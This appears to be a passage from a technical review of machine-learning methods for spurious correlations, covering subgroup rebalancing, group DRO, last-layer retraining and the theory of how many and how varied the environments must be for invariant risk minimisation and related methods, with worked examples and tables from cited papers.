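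*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) formulates the search over subsets of variables as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Standard solvers can discard whole groups of subsets without checking each one, and they bound how far the result could be from the best possible.

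The same formulation helps when the environments are too similar to identify all of S*. In that case, EILLS and the Bayesian method may include variables that are not causes. For each variable, Zhang and colleagues find the most nearly invariant set that excludes it. If this set is clearly not invariant, every invariant set must contain the variable, so the variable belongs to S*. This procedure has the same aim as ICP and also limits false discoveries, though its guarantee holds only for large samples. In their experiments, it found more of the true causes than ICP did.

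They attribute part of this gain to a stricter definition of invariance, which requires both the regression coefficients and the mean squared error to be equal in all environments. This definition assumes that the noise in the outcome is the same in every environment. In the example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, X has a coefficient of 1 in both environments but mean squared errors of 10 and 20, so a method using this definition would reject the set that EILLS correctly selects.

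## Changing how much each subgroup counts

Invariant learning restricts which features the model may use, while rebalancing changes the training data. At the hypothetical hospitals A and B, for example, a different mix of patients would make the scanner texture useless for predicting disease. Rebalancing needs no causal model and can work within a single dataset, but it requires knowing which feature is spurious and usually recording it for each example.

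### How a correlation depends on the mix

Suppose the label y and a spurious feature a both take the values 1 and −1, each half of the time. They agree in a subgroup that makes up a share ρ of the data, and they disagree in the rest. The product ay is 1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree, so their correlation is

$$\mathbb E[ay]=\rho\cdot 1+(1-\rho)\cdot(-1)=2\rho-1.$$

At ρ = 0.95 the correlation is 0.9, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 0. At hospitals A and B, texture and diagnosis agree in 1,700 of 2,000 scans, so ρ is 0.85 and the correlation is about 0.7.

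Researchers also use ρ to set the difficulty of a benchmark. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) builds versions of two text datasets with ρ between 0.5 and 0.99 by changing the number of examples in which the attribute and label don't match. In Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, ρ is 0.95. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

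Discarding agreeing examples until agreeing and disagreeing examples are equally common brings the correlation to zero, but at ρ = 0.95 this leaves only 10% of the data. Giving each disagreeing example a weight of ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 19 here, also brings the correlation to zero and keeps all the data. Even then, the model may use the feature, as in the X-ray example with the hazy patches.

### Undersampling and reweighting

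Undersampling discards examples from the larger subgroups until every subgroup is the size of the smallest. For hospitals A and B, this leaves 100 scans from each of the four subgroups. The texture rule is right on 50% of these 400 scans and the shadow rule on 80%, so a model that minimises errors uses the shadow rule. Reweighting has the same aim but keeps all 2,000 scans. It samples the four subgroups equally often, so each ill patient from B counts eight times as much as each ill patient from A.

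*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why discarding data can improve linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In one dimension, the boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes, and the larger class's most extreme example is usually further from its mean. With normally distributed data, the largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the largest of 100. The boundary therefore moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class, and undersampling the larger class moves it back. With uniformly distributed data, both classes reach nearly to the end of their range, so undersampling makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for unequal subgroups within equal classes.

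Reweighting does not have the same effect on such classifiers. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that undersampling can work in very large models where upweighting the minority fails (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*).

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights do not ensure equal results, because some subgroups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) therefore adjusts the weights during training. If P_g is the distribution of subgroup g, the method looks for the parameters θ that solve

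$$\min_\theta\max_g\ \mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]=\min_\theta\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the worst choice of weights puts everything on the subgroup with the highest loss. A solution is therefore robust to any change in the subgroups' proportions. The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues repeats three steps:

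1. Pick a subgroup at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the subgroup's weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η a step size, and rescale all weights to sum to 1.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the subgroup's weight.

For example, suppose two subgroups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the harder subgroup would have 88% of the weight after 20 draws from each. In practice, its loss falls as its weight grows.

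If the loss is convex in θ, some fixed set of weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting has a worst-case loss of 1.

They also compared the methods on three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and few of the men have it. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair task in which negation words suggest a contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

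| Dataset | Pooled training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, reweighting seems to have emphasised the rarest subgroup too much, at the expense of the others. Group DRO gave good results only with strong regularisation or early stopping, because once a model fits every training example, no subgroup has a high loss for group DRO to prioritise.

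*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller advantage for group DRO. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for undersampling, 78.4% for reweighting and 73.5% for pooled training. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI; on the other three datasets, undersampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying undersampling first, because it trains faster and depends less on tuning.

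Group DRO can also give too much weight to the wrong subgroup. If a third of the labels in one subgroup are wrong, its loss may stay high whatever the model does, so its weight keeps growing. On small datasets, nearly all the weight can end up on a single hard subgroup. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), whose training set includes only five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma, adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

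Subgroups can also be defined without a spurious feature. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of clinical tests they received, because doctors may order different tests in the future.

### Retraining only the last layer

Undersampling discards data that a network could use to learn useful features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, avoid this by balancing only the data for the final layer. They train a network normally on all the data, remove its last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset with subgroups of equal size. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the second stage is just a logistic regression.

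This works only if pooled training has learned the genuine features. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different values of ρ, then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

| ρ in training | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
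| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognised birds almost as well as the others once the background was removed. The problem was therefore mostly in how the last layer weighted the features. Retraining that layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, both close to group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points, as expected when a model stops using a feature that usually predicts the label.

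These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results when they trained networks from scratch on images that combine an easy spurious picture with a harder genuine one. The exception was a set of images in which a digit, much easier to recognise than the vehicle below it, always revealed whether that vehicle was a car or a truck. The network then learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well.

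Other results also suggest that retraining only the last layer has limits. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without their normal textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

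### What the methods need to know

The methods differ most in how many examples need a subgroup label, meaning a record of the spurious attribute as well as the class.

| Method | Subgroup labels needed to fit the model |
|---|---|
| Balancing classes only | None |
| Undersampling or reweighting subgroups | All training examples |
| Group DRO | All training examples |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set |

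Balancing classes is easy but can leave the correlation intact. Hospitals A and B together have 900 ill and 1,100 healthy patients, so equalising those numbers would hardly affect the texture rule.

The table leaves out the labels needed to choose between models. Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, the methods' worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. The best method with subgroup labels in training beat the best one without them by only 4.3 points. A few hundred labels for validation may therefore improve worst-group accuracy more than many thousands for training.

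*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that subgroup labels are often unavailable. One response is to guess the subgroups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a pre-trained model that classifies a row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation where 90% of the labelled rows came from two majority subgroups, TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% on average but 31% on the worst subgroup. Kim and colleagues cluster the model's internal representations within each class, treat the clusters as subgroups and apply group DRO to 0.016% of the parameters. The median share of minority rows' attention that went to their own subgroup rose from 23% to 56%, and worst-group accuracy improved. However, the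 clusters may not match the subgroups that matter.

### The best mix for a fixed amount of data

Someone who can still decide which data to collect faces a different question, namely how to divide a fixed budget. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the expected loss on subgroup g as

$$r_g=\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g,$$

where n_g is the number of examples from the subgroup and n is the total. The first term falls only with data from the subgroup itself, the second falls with any data, and δ_g is the loss that no amount of data removes. If γ_g is the subgroup's share of the population, the share of the training data that minimises the population's average loss is

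$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

Even in this simple model, the best mix of data depends on the objective and on how hard each subgroup is. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and p = 1. To minimise the average loss over the population, the minority should supply 25% of the data if σ² is the same for both subgroups, and half if its σ² is nine times as large. To minimise the worse of the two subgroups' losses, it should supply half if the subgroups are equally hard, and 90% if its σ² is nine times as large and the other terms are equal.

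In experiments on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues found that average loss barely changed over a wide middle range of subgroup mixtures, while the loss on individual subgroups changed considerably. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one subgroup was almost absent, but they helped less than collecting a better mix of data would have.

The best mix is hard to estimate beforehand. Rolf and colleagues fitted their model to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose the mix of two genres in a larger sample. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than mixing the genres equally or in proportion to their population shares. But for a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

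The model also can't represent the problem that motivates rebalancing. Both of its data terms can only fall as examples are added, but adding data from a second hospital made results worse in 43% of the chest X-ray comparisons.

### When a subgroup's share makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how much a subgroup benefits from its own data. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on new training sets of equal size, in which a subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for many attributes in chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits, with nine runs each. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the subgroup's share.

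In the real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a subgroup rises by 14 percentage points as its share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether all or none of its new training images showed them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source.

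Three properties commonly expected to predict which subgroups benefit from more data were not consistently related to the slope: rarity in the original training data, poor performance by the original model, and very unequal classes. For instance, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, but adding more of their data did not reduce the model's loss on them.

Alloula and colleagues propose that what matters is how far apart the subgroups lie in the representation that the model had already learned. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let Z be the representation, and suppose that for each label the distributions of Z in the two subgroups are at most ε apart. For two last layers trained on different mixtures, they then bound the difference in accuracy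 on a subgroup a:

$$|\text{Acc}'_a-\text{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|.$$

If ε is 0.02 and the two models have the same overall accuracy, their accuracies on the subgroup can differ by at most four percentage points, because a classifier can't treat two subgroups very differently if their representations are nearly the same.

For ordinary accuracy, the bound also requires the labels to be equally common in both subgroups. Suppose everyone at one hospital is ill, everyone at the other is healthy, and Z contains no information. Then ε is zero. A model trained on the first hospital always predicts illness, and one trained on the second never does. Both are right half the time overall, but their accuracies at each hospital differ by 100 points. The bound does hold for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, which Alloula and colleagues use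 in their experiments.

The bound guarantees a small effect when the distance is small, but the evidence that a large distance produces a large effect is empirical. Distance and slope were clearly correlated in all the real datasets, including when the researchers retrained whole networks. In two large pre-trained X-ray models, balancing the data by camera view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race did little, as expected from the distances. When the researchers added a training penalty that reduced the distance by about 13%, the slope fell from 0.01 to 0. This is weak evidence of causation because the slope was so small to begin with.

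These results do not contradict the 2ρ − 1 calculation, because Alloula and colleagues changed how many women or older patients were in the data, not how strongly sex or age correlated with the disease. A model may perform well on a subgroup without training on data from it, but still perform worse on that subgroup when it learns to predict the label from the subgroup's attribute.

### How close to balance is close enough

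Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, do vary that correlation. In their model, an input has a genuine part and a spurious part, both normally distributed around means that depend on the label and the attribute. A number m measures how easily each part reveals its attribute. They calculate the best linear classifier for a given training mixture and its adjusted accuracy, the average over the four subgroups. Applying their formulas with m = 2 for both parts and equally common labels gives these results:

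| ρ | Correlation | Accuracy where feature and label agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 95.6% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 97.3% | 70.9% | 84.1% |

Pan and colleagues evaluated a grid of 117,649 mixtures, including some with unequal labels. The balanced mixture had an adjusted accuracy of 0.921. The 90th percentile was 0.918, so about a tenth of all mixtures scored no more than 0.003 below the balanced one.

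Some unequal subgroup shares give exactly the same result as equal shares. If 80% of waterbirds and 80% of landbirds appear on water, the subgroups have shares of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%, but the background gives no information about the type of bird. The model requires only that the feature be independent of the label and that the labels be equally common, and equal subgroups are one way to achieve that. However, adjusted accuracy understates how much a slight imbalance hurts the worst group. At ρ = 0.6, the average is almost unchanged, but the worst group has lost 1.5 points.

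In this theory, no mixture can do better than a balanced one, because the theory assumes unlimited data and a balanced test population. In experiments with real networks and 343 mixtures per dataset, some unbalanced mixtures did slightly better, but the best of 343 noisy results will often exceed a single balanced result by chance.

The same formulas can help choose which data to add. Three numbers describe a mixture: how common the positive label is, and how often the feature agrees with the label among positive and among negative examples. Pan and colleagues estimate m for both parts from real results, calculate how adjusted accuracy changes with each of the three numbers, and shift the mixture in the direction that increases adjusted accuracy fastest. They then repeat this from the new mixture. Because the estimates of m may be poor, a cruder version uses only the sign of each change.

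This direction differs most from the direct path to balance when nearly all examples have the same label. In that case, it is probably better to add examples with the rare label first and address the background later. Starting from three such mixtures, the gradient rule improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance did on all four datasets. Pan and colleagues chose these mixtures because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so the typical gain should be smaller.

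They also used the rule to set the target for oversampling, which repeats examples from small subgroups. On one version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 37% with a balanced target and 54% with the rule's target. Their corresponding figures for undersampling can't all be right, since the worst-group accuracy they report for the balanced target (83.7%) is higher than the average over all groups (77.7%).

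### When the minority itself changes

All these methods change how much a subgroup counts without changing what it contains. Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the same subgroups, but it treats the 56 waterbirds on land as representative of all waterbirds on land.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested what happens when a minority group's examples differ between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men in their training set had no glasses, and those in their test set did. In coloured MNIST, they rotated the minority's digits by 90 degrees in the test set only. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after these changes, with their own method in the last row.

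| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured MNIST, shifted | CelebA | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

In one Waterbirds experiment, the minority group contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in testing. After some mislabelled species were corrected, this change lowered Group DRO's accuracy from 94.1% to 91.7%, so a moderate change of this kind need not reduce accuracy much.

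Their method extends group DRO by allowing for changes within each subgroup. Before each update, it moves an example's internal representation a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, then trains on the result. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the subgroup's size, so it is ten times as large for a subgroup of 100 as for one of 10,000. The improvement on CelebA shows that at least part of the drop there was avoidable, although the method still dropped by 18 points.

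*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses similar tests and adds one with online comments. It omits tests in which only the subgroups' proportions change, on the grounds that existing methods already perform about equally well on them and further tuning brings no improvement.

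## Do the datasets differ enough to reveal what is spurious?

Split models and invariant learning, unlike rebalancing, compare datasets to identify spurious relations. This works only if those relations differ between datasets, however large each dataset is. Most of the theory isolates this requirement by assuming unlimited data from each dataset.

### How many datasets IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an exact threshold for a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1, equally often in every environment as in any other, and the features are

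$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and noise in every environment, while the mean and noise of the d_e spurious features z_e depend on the environment. The learner receives only an input x computed from both sets of features.

If x is a linear function of the features, then apart from degenerate cases, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some combination of spurious features has the same best classifier in every environment. Using this combination lowers the training loss, so a predictor that includes it does better on the IRM objective than the best invariant predictor.

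For example, suppose two spurious features each have noise of variance 1. Their means for y = 1 are (1, 2) in one dataset and (2, 1) in the other, with opposite signs for y = −1. Their sum has a mean of 3 or −3 and a variance of 2 in both datasets. The best classifier based on the sum gives it a weight of 2 × 3/2 = 3 in both, so the sum appears invariant. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers learned from these two datasets when one genuine feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is added.

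| Features used | Means (1, 2) or (2, 1) | Means (1, 1) | Means (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of spurious features | 98% | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 99% | 96% | 20% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row, which does far worse than chance once the spurious relations reverse. Even the sum alone beats the genuine feature in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM can select such a predictor whenever the spurious combination separates the classes better than the invariant features do.

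A third training dataset with means (1, 1) reveals that the sum is spurious. The learned classifier still has high accuracy there, but the best weight on the sum is 2 instead of 3, so no single classifier is optimal in all three datasets. No other weighted sum of the spurious features has the same mean in all three datasets, unless both weights are zero. If the weights are a and b, the means in the first two datasets are equal only if a = b. The mean is then 3a in those datasets and 2a in the third, so a must be zero. A third dataset with means (0, 3) would not have helped, because the sum would again have a mean of 3.

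Each additional dataset can therefore rule out one direction. For a similar reason, common-specific decomposition needs one more dataset than there are spurious directions. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proves the same threshold, without assuming Gaussian noise, for a method that requires the average product of prediction and label to be equal in every dataset. This requirement gives one linear equation for each dataset after the first. The paper also shows that IRMv1 can fail with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two datasets, although two datasets are enough for exact IRM in this case. As in the two-bit example, IRMv1 admits extra solutions that use the spurious feature.

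Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. With up to six datasets, IRM mostly behaved like pooled training, and with more than six it came close to the invariant predictor. They had to tune the penalty and learning rate carefully, because training often collapsed to the pooled solution. A set of medical images could easily have hundreds of spurious features, but few studies can pool scans from hundreds of hospitals.

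### Choosing among given variables

The threshold is high because IRM can combine features freely. ICP and EILLS can only include or exclude whole variables, so they may need fewer datasets. In the example, regressing the label on either spurious variable alone gives a coefficient of 0.5 in one dataset and 0.4 in the other. Regressing it on both gives (0.17, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.17). The coefficients differ between datasets in each case, so two datasets are enough to identify both variables as spurious, since these methods cannot replace the two variables with their sum.

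Even two very different datasets can fail to expose a single variable, however. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example in which X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=sY+\eta.$$

X₁ and ε have variance 0.5, η has variance 1, and s is 0.5 in one dataset and 2 in the other. The coefficient of Y on X₂ is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both datasets, so X₂ alone looks as invariant as X₁ alone. Both also have an average squared error of 0.5. However, ICP would reject X₂ because it also compares the size of the errors, and the error for X₂ is 0.8 in one dataset and 0.2 in the other. A third dataset with s = 1 would also rule out X₂, because the coefficient there would be 0.5. Wu and colleagues construct similar cases in which two candidate sets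 remain with two environments, and adding a third environment leaves only one.

The datasets must also reveal when a genuine variable is missing. According to *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), the true set of variables can be identified if leaving one out breaks invariance, adding a spurious variable also breaks it, and no spurious variable can exactly make up for a missing genuine one.

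Several sets can still pass the test. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains all direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The direct causes alone form the smallest such set. The larger sets are safe for prediction under these conditions, but a researcher who read every variable in them as a cause would be misled.

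### Why more datasets may not help with non-linear features

The threshold need not hold for a non-linear model, which can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that checks whether an input's spurious features lie close to their class mean in some training environment. If they do, the predictor uses only the invariant features; otherwise, it uses all the features, as a model trained on the pooled data would.

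Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. A typical example lies about 10 units from its class mean. If "close" means within 14.1 units, the paper's bound implies that at most four training examples in a million lie farther away. This predictor is almost identical to the invariant one on the training data, and its IRM penalty is close to zero.

Suppose the class means at a new hospital are 20 units from all the training means. Nearly every patient there lies outside the familiar regions, so the predictor behaves like the pooled model. If the spurious relations are strong enough and reverse at the new hospital, the theorem gives an error rate of at least about 97%.

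This theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but it does not show that training will find it. Gradient descent on a neural network might well find a simpler one. But a low penalty in the training environments does not guarantee invariance in others, and detecting the problem from samples could require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is reliable here only if the training environments roughly cover the test environments, and in that case Rosenfeld and colleagues expect pooled training to do about as well.

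### Many datasets or different datasets

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures how much datasets differ instead of only counting them. The input has d dimensions, of which k are invariant. In the paper's main model, the spurious part of the input in environment *e* is

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)}=\mu^{(e)}Y+\text{noise}.$$

The separation γ is the largest difference between any two datasets in any single entry of μ. If γ is zero, all the datasets have the same distribution in this model, and no amount of data identifies the invariant part.

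A large γ is not enough, because it reflects only the entry that varies most. To check every direction, the paper uses the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures variation in the direction that varies least. The table applies both measures to the example with two spurious features.

| Means in the training datasets | γ | λ_min |
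|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3) and (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.4, 1.4) | 1 | 0.04 |
| (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Moving the two datasets further apart triples γ but does not help reveal the sum. The third row has enough datasets to pass the count threshold, but the new one adds very little information. Because the required sample size is proportional to 1/λ_min, this collection needs about 25 times as much data as the one in the last row.

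A positive λ_min requires at least d − k + 1 datasets, the same threshold as in the linear theorem for IRM. The paper presents a positive λ_min as a sufficient but not necessary condition, because fewer datasets can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

With finite data, there is a critical number of examples per dataset,

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

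where |𝓔| is the number of datasets. Well below n*, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Well above it, the best method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The formula assumes that λ_min is at least a fixed multiple of γ², so that no direction is left almost unchanged.

Suppose four of seven dimensions are invariant, so k(d − k) = 12. The last two columns leave out the constant of proportionality, so only their ratios matter.

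| Datasets | γ | Critical size per dataset | Critical size in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 48 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3 | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Doubling γ cuts the data needed from each dataset to a quarter, and so cuts the total to a quarter too. Quadrupling the number of datasets by adding similar ones also cuts the data needed from each to a quarter, but leaves the total unchanged. With a fixed budget, a few hospitals with very different practices may therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

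Simulations in the paper support this. With 20 features, four of them invariant, and four datasets, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features identified from 20%, the same as random guessing, to 100%. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 70% to 100%. The eigenvalue condition would require 17 datasets, but the task was again to choose among given features rather than find arbitrary directions.

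The evidence from images is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74% in the "low diversity" setting and 86% in the "high diversity" setting. But the researchers created the second setting by weakening the spurious correlation, which helps any method, and pooled training also improved, from 68% to 84%. IRM's lead shrank from six points to two, although more informative environments should have increased it. On coloured MNIST, where they varied the difference between environments directly, the lead grew only from seven points to eight.

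The paper also proposes a simple diagnostic that measures how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between datasets and takes the median over all features. A low median suggests that collecting different datasets would help more than collecting additional examples from similar ones. But the diagnostic examines features one at a time, so it can miss a combination of spurious features whose correlation with the label is stable. For example, if two spurious features have means (1, 2) in one dataset and (2, 1) in the other, each feature's correlation with the label is 0.71 in one dataset and 0.89 in the other, but their sum has a correlation of 0.90 in both.

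### When the answer exists but is too slow to find

Even if the datasets identify the invariant relation, finding it may take too long. Gu and colleagues study a simplified problem in which an analyst knows the exact covariances of all variables in two environments and must decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero vector of regression coefficients in both. Checking one set takes only simple arithmetic, but 100 variables form about 10³⁰ sets.

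They prove that this problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it. The NP-hardness proof translates logical formulas into pairs of covariance matrices, so that each way of making a formula true corresponds to one invariant set.

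The problem remains hard even when the true set is identifiable, and when every non-invariant set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. More data or greater separation between those predictions therefore doesn't remove the worst case. Ordinary regression on the same matrices is easy, so the difficulty comes from the search for invariance.

Approximation does not solve the problem in general either. Gu and colleagues show that for invariance, guaranteeing even a reasonable prediction error is NP-hard. By contrast, statisticians who want a regression with few variables can penalise the absolute size of the coefficients, which is fast and usually predicts reasonably well even if it picks some wrong variables.

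They therefore propose a method that is fast under extra conditions. It adds a penalty on each coefficient to the pooled loss, with a larger penalty for variables that make predictions vary more between environments. Without the penalty, the method is pooled regression. A large enough penalty yields the invariant predictor if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. An intermediate penalty keeps some of the predictive power of unstable variables, which is useful if the new environment is likely to resemble the old ones.

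*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* gives another hardness result, for randomly generated data. It assumes that there is a prediction problem with these properties:

- The outcome depends on the inputs only through one hidden combination of a few of them.
- A computer can generate examples quickly without knowing the combination.
- A polynomial number of examples is enough to identify the combination by exhaustive search.
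- Even a rough estimate of the combination would solve an underlying problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

The paper turns this into a problem with several environments by adding a spurious feature. This feature equals the outcome times a number that differs between environments, plus noise. Two environments are enough. Recovering the invariant direction now requires finding the hidden combination. Exhaustive search can find it with a polynomial number of examples, but under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can.

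The result depends entirely on that assumption. The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers believe this problem is hard, but the paper does not derive the assumption from it, and it shows that one simple candidate for the prediction problem is easy.

The spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the outcome changes between environments, so it is also not the source of the difficulty. A researcher with a single dataset and no spurious feature would have the same trouble finding the hidden combination. The theorem by Gu and colleagues is therefore better evidence that finding invariance itself takes a lot of computation.

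Neither result implies that typical datasets are hard. For example, if invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, an analyst can test them one at a time. But in simulations designed to be difficult, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

### Guessing the environments

Pooled data often come without a record of their sources, and even recorded sources may be too coarse to reveal what is spurious. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs. In each of two datasets, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The photographer's signature also predicts the animal, but in opposite directions in the two datasets. Comparing the datasets shows that the signature is spurious, but the background still looks invariant. Separating the 90%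 of photographs with the usual background from the other 10% within each dataset would show that the background is spurious too.

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) is meant to find such divisions. It clusters the examples by how the features currently classed as unstable relate to the label, treats the clusters as environments, and selects the features whose relation to the label is stable across them. It then clusters the examples again using the remaining features, and repeats the two steps. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) presents a neural network with several output heads that also learns the environments and the invariant predictor together.

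Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the mistakes of a pooled model instead. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data.
2. Divide the examples into two environments so that the reference model violates IRM's condition as much as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments, using IRM or group DRO.

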